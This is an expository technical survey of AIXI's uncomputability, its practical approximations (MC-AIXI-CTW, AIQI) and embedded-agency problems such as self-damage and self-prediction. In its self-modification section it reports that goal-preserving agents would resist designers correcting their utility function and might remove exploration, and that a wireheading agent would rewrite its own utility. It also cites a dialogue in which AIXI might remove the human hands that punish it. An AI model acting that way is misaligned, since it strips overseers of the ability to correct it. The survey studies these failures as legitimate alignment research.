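### Why no algorithm computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. They scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, and suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy $\pi$.

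1. Build an environment $\mu$ that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards.
2. Since $\mu$ is computable, the mixture contains it with some positive weight $w$.
3. AIXI follows $\pi$ in this environment and receives 0 forever. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, which is 0.
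4. Every percept fits $\mu$ perfectly, so the share of $\mu$ in the mixture never falls below $w$. Deviating is therefore always worth at least $w$ to AIXI.
5. Eventually AIXI's estimate for following $\pi$ falls below $w$, and it should deviate. But $\pi$ was supposed to be AIXI's policy.

If $\mu$ had a weight of $2^{-20}$, for example, AIXI would deviate once it expected less than about a millionth of the maximum reward. The construction resembles the dogmatic prior, except that deviating leads to heaven instead of hell. It works for every universal machine, and for finite lifetimes if $m$ is large enough.

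For every computable deterministic agent, there is a computable adversarial environment of this kind in which the agent earns nothing, though a single different action would have earned it the maximum from then on. Therefore, no approximation of AIXI can do well in all the environments AIXI considers.

Settling for a near-optimal action doesn't always make the problem computable either. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine under which one action gives a reward of ½ and another gives 1 if a certain program halts and 0 if it does not. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of the best value would therefore have to choose the second action exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

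### Computable substitutes for the mixture

Hutter's own computable version is AIXI*tl*. According to *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), AIXI*tl* runs all programs up to length $l$ for at most $t$ steps in each cycle and uses the output with the highest provable lower bound on its value. With $l=100$ bits there are more than $10^{30}$ programs to run per cycle, so the agent is far from practical.

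*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) lists three problems that a computable version of AIXI has to solve: programs may loop forever, there are infinitely many of them, and the calculations use real numbers. AIXI*tl* addresses the first problem by limiting running time and the second by limiting program length. Katayama instead writes the environment models in a language whose programs always finish each step, and keeps programs of every length. Because long programs have tiny weights, an algorithm can compute each action's value to any desired number of digits, and digits it has fixed never change. This is stronger than limit computability, where any guess may later turn out to be wrong.

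Comparing two numbers digit by digit still never ends if they are exactly equal. To avoid such ties, Katayama changes each program's weight by a tiny random amount, for example of relative size at most $2^{-64}$. The probability of an exact tie is then zero, and the whole calculation finishes with probability 1.

The drawback is a smaller set of environments. Katayama considers this acceptable because a physical world can imitate a Turing machine over many steps but should not have to finish an unlimited computation within a single step. The planning tree is as large as before.

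### Sparse sampling

Most practical planners reduce the tree by drawing random percepts instead of listing them all. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, need only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. For AIXI's problem, the state is the history and the simulator is the agent's predictor. The procedure is:

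1. At the current state, call the simulator $C$ times for each action.
2. Do the same at every state it returns, and continue to depth $H$.
3. Write 0 at the end points.
4. Working backwards, average over the $C$ samples for each action and take the maximum over actions.

A sparse tree keeps the maxima but replaces each sum over percepts with an average of $C$ random samples. With $k$ actions and $H$ steps, it has about $(kC)^H$ end points, however many percepts are possible. For example, with 2 actions, 65,536 percepts and 4 steps, a full tree has about $3\times10^{20}$ end points, while a sparse tree with 10 samples per action has 160,000.

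Ten samples are far too few to estimate the probabilities of 65,536 percepts, but the planner only needs the average value that follows an action. The accuracy of a sample average depends on the spread of the values and on $C$, not on the number of possible percepts. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal if $C$ and $H$ are large enough. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, their formulas give a depth $H$ of 101 and a sample count $C$ of almost nine trillion per action at each node. The theorem explains why sampling can work, but the trees it requires are too large for it to be used to set $C$ in practice.

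The number of simulator calls still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Kearns and colleagues show that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. In a binary tree of depth $H$ with a reward at only one randomly chosen leaf, a planner that has only a simulator must search for that leaf, which takes on the order of $2^H$ calls. A tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves.

Because discounting reduces the influence of distant estimates, the planner can draw fewer samples deeper in the tree. One scheme for doing this reduces the running time to about the square root of the original. If a rough estimate of future value is available, using it instead of 0 at the end points also helps.

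### The ρUCT tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. The search algorithm of Veness and colleagues, called ρUCT, adapts a method that had done well in computer Go. The ρ stands for whatever model of the environment the agent uses. Each simulation is one imagined future, with four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start at the current history and move down the existing tree. At an action node, choose an action by the formula below. At a percept node, draw one percept from the model.
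2. **Expansion.** On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
3. **Random playout.** From there, take random actions and draw percepts from the model until the horizon.
4. **Backup.** Go back along the path and update the average reward total stored at each node.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. After the real percept arrives, it can keep the part of the tree below that percept.

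During selection, any action not yet tried at a node comes first. After that, the search picks the action with the highest

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total after action $a$, $m$ is the number of steps left in the search, and $T$ counts visits. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours rarely tried actions. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 60 for L with a scaled average of 0.50 and 40 for R with a scaled average of 0.45. With $c=1$, L scores $0.50+0.277=0.777$ and R scores $0.45+0.339=0.789$, so the next simulation tries R. If R keeps doing worse, the search tries it less often but never stops trying it.

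The backup stores at each action node the average over all the actions tried there, not the maximum. Here that average is $0.6\cdot0.50+0.4\cdot0.45=0.48$, although the better action has an average of 0.50. As the search tries L more and more often, the node's average approaches that of L.

| Method | At percept nodes | At action nodes | Typical error with few samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expectimax | Sum over all percepts | Maximum | None |
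| Sparse sampling | Average of $C$ samples | Maximum of noisy averages | Too high |
| ρUCT | Average over sampled percepts | Average that drifts towards the best action | Too low |

With unlimited simulations, ρUCT's estimates converge to the full expectimax values for its model. With few simulations, they depend heavily on the random playouts, which can give a good plan a very low estimate if it requires several correct actions in a row.

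Veness and colleagues update the model with every simulated percept so that the agent's beliefs match the imagined path, then reverse the updates before the next simulation.

### MC-AIXI-CTW and its experiments

Veness and colleagues combined ρUCT with a predictor called context tree weighting to make an agent usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent encodes actions and percepts as bits and predicts one percept bit at a time. Its predictor is a mixture of small decision trees, each of which uses the most recent bits to select a probability for the next one. If a situation has been followed by $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability of a one is $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$, or 0.7 after three ones and one zero.

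The mixture contains every such tree up to a maximum depth $D$ and gives smaller trees more weight. It can contain around $2^{2^D}$ trees, but the algorithm adds up their predictions in time proportional to $D$. The mixture's probabilities always sum to 1, so the problems with environments that stop early don't arise.

This mixture is much narrower than AIXI's because it can only use the last $D$ bits. In the experiments, $D$ was at most 96. In a small grid world, where each step takes 4 bits, 96 bits cover 24 steps. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, where each step takes 26 bits, they cover fewer than four.

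The agent first learned each task while taking many random actions. Its average reward was then measured over 5,000 steps without them. The paper lists these settings as sufficient for near-optimal play. The last column shows the result when a simpler planner replaced the tree search. This planner ran the same number of simulations, took random actions after the first action in each, and averaged the total rewards.

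| Task | Look-ahead (steps) | Experience (steps) | Simulations per action | Search time | Average reward | Without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
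| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The paper gives an optimum only for Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. The reported average of 0.06 matches this after rounding.

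In rock-paper-scissors, the agent scored exactly the optimum of 0.25 points per round. The opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until losing to rock, which takes three rounds on average and has an expected total score of zero, and then to play paper, which is certain to win. This earns an average of one point every four rounds.

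In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a reward of −100). Listening gives a reward of −1 and reports the correct side 85% of the time. If every opened door starts a new round, listening until one side has been reported two more times than the other earns an average of about 1.08 per step. The agent's average of 1.12 is slightly higher, but opening the tiger's door a few more or fewer times can shift an average over 5,000 steps by more than that difference.

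Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. The planner without a tree scored −0.97, close to the −1 per step of an agent that only listens. In its simulations, every plan continued with random actions, which often opened the wrong door. Veness and colleagues suggest that on most of their tasks, planning several steps ahead mattered less than learning an accurate model. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for the predictor than for the tree search.

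The experiments also departed from AIXI's rule in two ways. AIXI plans to the end of its life, but this agent always looked a fixed number of steps ahead, so it could postpone a growing reward forever, as described earlier. The agent also explored partly through random actions, not only through planning. In tic-tac-toe, the scheduled rate of random actions was still 61% after 500,000 steps.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. With 4 actions and $2^{16}$ observations, a full four-step tree would have up to $5\times10^{21}$ paths. The agent used 500 simulations per action during learning. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and more simulations, but the optimal score is unknown.

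### Predicting returns instead of searching a tree

The 2017 study of discount functions also used Monte Carlo search for planning, but for AIμ. In 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which uses neither an environment model nor a tree.

For each possible action, AIQI predicts the return, meaning the discounted sum of the next $H$ rewards, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture over ways of predicting returns from histories. The agent picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return. It maximizes only over the current action and does not sum over percepts, because the predicted return already reflects how the agent is likely to act afterwards.

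AIQI uses several predictors in turn because returns become known only after a delay. With $H=4$, the return from step 20 includes the rewards of steps 20 to 23, so the agent cannot know it at step 21. The predictor used at step 21 therefore learns only from the returns of steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The last of these covers steps 17 to 20, which are already complete. Three other predictors handle the steps in between.

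The paper proves that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value and stays there, with probability 1. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for small $\varepsilon$ in all computable environments. The main assumption is that the predictor's mixture includes the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own behaviour. The known way to satisfy this assumption for a broad class of environments uses an idealised oracle, so in this general form AIQI, like AIXI, is a theoretical ideal.

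The guarantee allows permanent random exploration, with the dangers described earlier. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem's conditions allow $\tau=0.001$. With two actions, the agent then takes each action with probability at least 0.0005 at every step. If one action is always fatal, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1%.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to find a better plan in records of someone else's poor play. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step of an episode, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then changes, and 0.2 if it starts with any other action. In the records, players who started with action 1 completed the sequence only 10% of the time. AIQI therefore predicts a reward of 0.1 for starting with action 1 and prefers to start with a different action. A planner with a model of the task would predict that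 it could get a reward of 1 by choosing action 1 at every step.

The experiments compared a computable AIQI, also based on context tree weighting, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI did better for the same computing time in all three, since it does not search before each action. However, MC-AIXI-CTW ran for only 10,000 steps with 200 simulations per action, or 40 on the grid. The original MC-AIXI-CTW experiments used 5,000 simulations for rock-paper-scissors and five million steps of experience for poker. The comparison shows that AIQI needs less computation on small tasks, but according to the paper, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation.

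AIQI's experiments also used settings outside the range its theorem covers. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires at least 1,000 return levels and a horizon of 66 steps. The experiments used 9 or 13 levels and horizons between 2 and 12.

### How to judge an approximation

A planner cannot account for rewards beyond its horizon. One way to test whether the horizon is too short is to build a task whose reward needs $d$ steps of preparation and increase $d$ until the planner fails. Another is to double the look-ahead and check whether the chosen action changes. An unchanged action is only weak evidence that the horizon is long enough. In the earlier example of a gamble with a 1% chance of success, the planner chooses the safe action with look-aheads of 15, 30 and 60 steps, and chooses the gamble only when the look-ahead exceeds 66 steps.

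Increasing the look-ahead without adding simulations leaves fewer simulations for each plan. If 500 simulations were divided evenly among 4 actions at each step, every one-step plan would get 125 of them, but every four-step sequence of actions would get only about two. A search like ρUCT partly offsets this by concentrating simulations on promising actions, but it can identify those actions only from the samples it has.

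With too few samples at a percept node, the planner can miss a rare disaster. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise. The risky action has an expected reward of −0.01. With 50 samples, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the loss, in which case the planner will value the action at 1. It takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once. Repeating the search from the same history with different random numbers helps to reveal this fault, because the recommended action will vary from run to run.

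Sampling noise can also inflate values at action nodes. If two actions each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, both are worth 0.5. But if a planner estimates each value from ten samples and takes the larger estimate, the result averages 0.588. Sparse sampling introduces this excess at every level, so over ten steps it adds at least 0.88 to a true value of 5. With 1,000 samples per action, the excess per level falls to about 0.009. A simple way to detect this inflation is to compare the planner's predicted total with the reward it actually collects.

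Errors in the model grow with depth even if the search is perfect. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most $\delta$ for any event, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error in the first reward's expected value is then at most $\delta$, in the second at most $2\delta$, and so on, which gives a total of up to

$$\delta\,(1+2+\cdots+n)=\delta\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

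over $n$ steps. For $\delta=0.01$ this is 0.1 over 4 steps but 0.78 over 12. The bound that Veness and colleagues prove for their predictor's squared value errors likewise grows with the cube of the horizon. A longer look-ahead therefore helps only if the model is accurate enough to support it. The maximum makes matters worse, because it favours exactly those actions whose value the model overestimates.

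In a test environment with known probabilities, a tester can find out which of these faults matters most by changing one component at a time. If replacing the learned model with the true probabilities raises the score, the model is at fault, and if running more simulations raises it, the search used too few. The balance between experience and search varied in the 2010 experiments. Kuhn poker needed five million steps of experience but only 250 simulations per action, while Tiger needed 25,000 of each.

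## What the rule assumes about the agent's own future choices

AIXI's rule assumes that the agent will always choose optimally, so it doesn't account for actions that change how the agent will make later choices. When such actions are possible, a planner can choose badly even with an accurate model, an exhaustive search and a long enough horizon.

### What each later maximum asserts

At step $k$ the agent controls only $a_k$. The maxima over $a_{k+1}$ to $a_m$ stand for choices it has yet to make. Each maximum amounts to a prediction that, whatever percept arrives, the agent will still be running, will have exactly the beliefs that the history implies, and will take the action that is best by the same sum, with the same rewards and the same last step.

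The tree assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions. In $\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$, the actions are free variables, which the programs read as if they were supplied from outside the world. A program determines what follows each action, but it cannot make one action more likely than another, so no percept or earlier action can change how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect to be part of the game.

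The assumption about future choices is correct for AIXI as a mathematical object, because its definition fixes an optimal action for every history and, with a fixed $m$, the agent keeps to its plans. A moving horizon can make it depart from them, as shown earlier. The assumption can also fail when a physical machine runs an approximation of AIXI, because heat, radiation or a blow can change what the machine does next.

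### An action that damages the agent

Suppose two steps remain. Action A pays 1 and action B pays 0. At the second step, a green button pays 10 and a red one pays 0, whichever action came first. But A damages the machine, so that it will press red. The planning tree gives

$$V(\text{A})=1+\max(10,0)=11,\qquad V(\text{B})=0+\max(10,0)=10$$

and the agent chooses A. The true totals are 1 for A and 10 for B, so the choice costs it 9.

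The tree models the environment correctly, since pressing green after A would give a reward of 10. The error is in the second maximum, which assumes the machine is certain to press green after A. If the machine presses it with probability $p$, A is worth $1+10p$, and B is better whenever $p$ is below 0.9.

If A instead jammed the green button, so that pressing it gave no reward, a program could describe this, and A would get its correct value of 1 in the tree. AIXI can therefore plan around a broken arm, which changes what its actions achieve. It can also plan around a death that ends all percepts, which appears in the tree as missing probability. It cannot represent damage that leaves its actions working but changes which ones it takes.

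### Could AIXI learn from the damage?

Suppose the two-step problem repeats many times, with someone repairing the machine after each round. Whenever AIXI chooses A, its history records that it received 1, pressed red and received 0, for a total of 1. A program in which green always gives 10 and red always gives 0 predicts exactly these rewards, so the damage gives AIXI no evidence against that program.

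A rival program might model green as giving no reward after A. It also fits the history, because the damaged machine never presses green after A. If this program is $b$ bits longer and no other rivals matter, its share of the weight stays at $1/(2^b+1)$ no matter how many rounds pass. With $b=4$, A is worth $1+10\cdot\tfrac{16}{17}\approx10.4$ to AIXI, which keeps choosing it forever. With $b=3$, A is worth about 9.9 and AIXI chooses B, but only because it gives weight to a nonexistent fault in the button.

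*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but this does not help here because the damaged machine departs from that policy.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a more realistic case, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. An AIXI-like robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

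Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* considers several ways to teach AIXI about its own hardware. One is to add a scanner that reports the state of its transistors. AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's output without considering that its future choices depend on those transistors. Another is to punish it whenever it approaches something dangerous. It would learn to avoid the punishment, but it might still suspect a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jump to find out. It might also notice that the punishments come from human hands and try to remove the hands. People who see someone else suffer brain damage can conclude that the same could happen to them. According to the dialogue, AIXI cannot draw this conclusion, because it has no reason to regard itself as one of the agents it observes.

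Hutter is more optimistic, according to a commenter on the dialogue who discussed the issue with him. In his view, an agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and can read the result. From this it can learn how its own machinery works, though it may never learn about the component that computes its actions and keeps them in memory. He expects this gap not to matter in practice. Another commenter suggests that AIXI could find a computer whose outputs always match its own actions and test the connection by making a trivial change to the computer at a harmless moment.

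These replies work best if the history records what the agent meant to do instead of what the machine did. In the button example, the record would then show that the agent chose green after A and received 0. This contradicts the program in which green always gives a reward, so a single round would lower the value of A to 1. Wyeth and Hutter have designed a variant of AIXI along these lines, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI". At every step it recalculates the actions it would have chosen in the past, and treats any interference with them as part of the environment. It still needs to survive some damage to learn from it, so its designers would have to expose it to harmless interference before it encountered anything fatal.

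### Planning with the policy the agent will really have

The most direct repair is to replace each later maximum with the action the agent's future policy will actually take. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action both does something in the world and chooses a policy for the next step. It compares three ways of valuing such actions.

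An "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it installs a different one. AIXI's rule makes this assumption and values A at 11. Everitt and colleagues prove that two actions that differ only in the policy they install have the same ignorant value. If a third action, C, paid 0 like B but did the same damage as A, the ignorant agent would value both B and C at 10. Its choice between them, and so whether it damaged itself, would depend only on its tie-breaking rule.

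A "realistic" agent evaluates the future using the policy it will have by then, and judges the results by its current utility function. It values A at 1 and chooses B. The paper proves that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, at least in the situations it reaches. The agent may still change its code, for example to run faster, if the change does not make its choices worse.

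A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it then gets maximum utility, and it stops caring about chess. A "realistic" agent leaves the function alone, because its later self would otherwise play worse chess.

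The realistic agent must know in advance how each action will affect its policy. The paper assumes this knowledge and does not settle how an agent could learn that a radioactive room will change its behaviour. Because the agent protects its present goals, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. It may also remove a mechanism that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers the reward it expects.

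### Treating actions as random variables

An agent that does not know how its actions will affect its policy could try to predict its own behaviour from experience. In his 2007 paper, Hutter suggested treating the agent's actions, like its percepts, as random variables with a universal distribution, and then conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this idea as "joint AIXI", in which programs predict the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts.

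Joint AIXI treats the agent's own actions as evidence. Suppose two programs have predicted the same percepts so far, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. Joint AIXI multiplies the odds in favour of the first program by 9, while AIXI leaves them unchanged.

Joint AIXI does not solve the damage problem, because it changes the predictor but keeps the maxima over future actions. Even if it is almost certain that it will press red after A, it still plans as if it could choose green, and so values A at 11.

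Joint AIXI also loses a guarantee about prediction. In an environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the next percept, AIXI's mixture always gives the correct sequence of percepts a probability above some fixed positive number, however long the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability under the joint mixture falls towards 0. No algorithm can generate those sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. But no algorithm can compute AIXI's own policy either, so its actions need not follow a pattern that the joint mixture can learn.

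Normalising the joint mixture at each step, as described earlier for semimeasures, restores part of the guarantee. In a deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to hold in environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

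### How much of a plan counts as evidence

If a planning agent treats its actions as evidence, it has to decide whether its intended future actions are evidence too. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines this question for an agent whose environment has a hidden state that can influence both its percepts and its actions.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about some single decisions, and Newcomb's problem is a well-known example. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing \$1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the box is full.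 Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already inside.

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, evidential decision theory splits into two versions. An action-evidential agent conditions only on its next action, and a policy-evidential agent conditions on its entire plan. The paper proves that intervening on the whole plan gives the same prediction of the next percept as intervening on the next action, so causal decision theory has only one version.

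The two evidential versions disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause the infection, but it is evidence of being infected. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent does not count its plan as evidence, so it sees the doctor.

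Everitt and colleagues compare the theories by the rewards they earn and find that none does best in every problem. The causal agent earns less in Newcomb's problem, and both evidential agents forgo the pleasure of petting a kitten, even though petting it is harmless. A causal agent can sometimes reduce its loss by committing in advance. If it can pay \$300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes, it signs, takes one box and ends up with \$700,000. An evidential agent takes one box without a contract and ends up with \$1,000,000.

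All three theories keep the assumption behind the later maxima. Each evaluates a plan by assuming that the agent will carry it out, so each would value A at 11. The paper acknowledges that the environment might modify the agent's algorithm and lead it to depart from its plan, but deals only with problems that arise during planning.

### Replacing the maxima with self-prediction

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which maximises only over the current action. For later actions it uses a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following. Each action it takes shifts the weights in $\zeta$ towards the policies that predicted it. With $h'=h_{<k}a_ke_k$ for the history after the next percept, the rule begins

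$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\Bigl[r_k+\sum_{a_{k+1}}\zeta(a_{k+1}\mid h')\;Q(h'a_{k+1})\Bigr]$$

where $Q$ is the value of continuing in the same way, with an average over actions in place of each maximum. (The paper discounts later rewards instead of using a last step.)

Self-AIXI can learn from the damage. Suppose $\zeta$ gives a share of 0.95 to a reliable policy, which always presses green, and a share of 0.05 to a fragile one, which presses red after A. In the first round, A is worth $1+0.95\cdot10=10.5$, so the agent chooses it. The machine then presses red, which rules out the reliable policy. From the next round on, A is worth 1 and the agent chooses B.

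Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI for a different reason. An agent that searches the whole tree at every step discards most of that work and starts again after the next percept. Self-AIXI instead learns from its earlier choices, much as the game-playing program MuZero trains a policy to predict the actions its search recommends. In small experiments with context tree weighting, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

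Self-prediction can also make an agent too cautious. Wyeth describes an agent that swims very well and wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself drown. If reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put 5 and drowning 0, AIXI jumps in because it assumes that it will swim. If Self-AIXI expects to swim with a probability of only 0.4, it values jumping at 4, so it stays put and never learns that it would have chosen to swim.

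The maxima therefore have an advantage as well as a drawback. They let an agent rely on its later good judgment, which the swimmer needs but the damaged machine lacks. Wyeth sees this trade-off as inherent.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's own policy belongs to the class that $\zeta$ covers. The second, called being "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse than optimal the agent's behaviour can be after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that this second condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it almost assumes the conclusion, since the swimmer would have to know that it would swim if it jumped, without ever having jumped.

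*A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids the second assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability at every step. This agent comes close to the best possible value in the long run. In the island example, it eventually jumps by chance and discovers that it swims. However, it never stops exploring at random, which carries the dangers described earlier.

Other work has shown how to satisfy the first assumption. It is hard to build a class of policies that contains an agent reasoning about that same class, because the agent's behaviour depends on what it predicts about itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a version of Self-AIXI whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. They use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the behaviour of programs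 that can consult the same oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, but the agents that use them still have unlimited computing power, so this construction does not show how a real machine should divide its effort between thinking and acting.

### Agents that belong to their own universe

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them in a single mixture over "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent can then learn about similar agents from its own actions.

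The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. But if the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability $c$, cooperating has an expected reward of $3c$ and defecting has an expected reward of $c+5(1-c)$. Cooperating is better when $c$ is above $5/7$, or about 0.71. A universal prior gives such beliefs more weight because describing one program that runs twice takes fewer bits than describing two unrelated programs.

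The paper's ideal agent follows the action-evidential rule and keeps the maxima over later actions. When it plans, it replaces its predictions about its own actions with the policy it is optimising, so it too would value A at 11. The paper also defines agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. With one planned step, such an agent would value A at $1+10p$, where $p$ is its predicted probability of pressing green.

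If the true universe has positive weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions converge to the truth as it acts. The paper proves that several such agents come to play a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no agent takes. The agent must also give every action some probability in advance, because otherwise it could not predict that action's consequences.

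A universal mixture over computable universes would not contain the agent. The paper solves this with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which makes predictions about programs that themselves use the inductor. A computer could not run either one exactly.

Wyeth proposes a similar agent that plans only one step ahead. He argues that it can learn how interference such as radiation changes its actions, provided its hypothesis class covers the environment, its policy and the interference, and every action has some fixed minimum probability. With a reflective oracle, it matters little whether the agent starts with one joint mixture or two separate ones, because each gives the other's predictions positive weight. An agent that starts by treating itself as separate from its environment can therefore learn that the two are connected, and vice versa.

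Wyeth also tried to show when such an agent would do as well as one that plans with maxima. He stated a theorem that if the agent is confident enough that it will keep choosing by the same one-step rule, its policy is close to optimal. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated.
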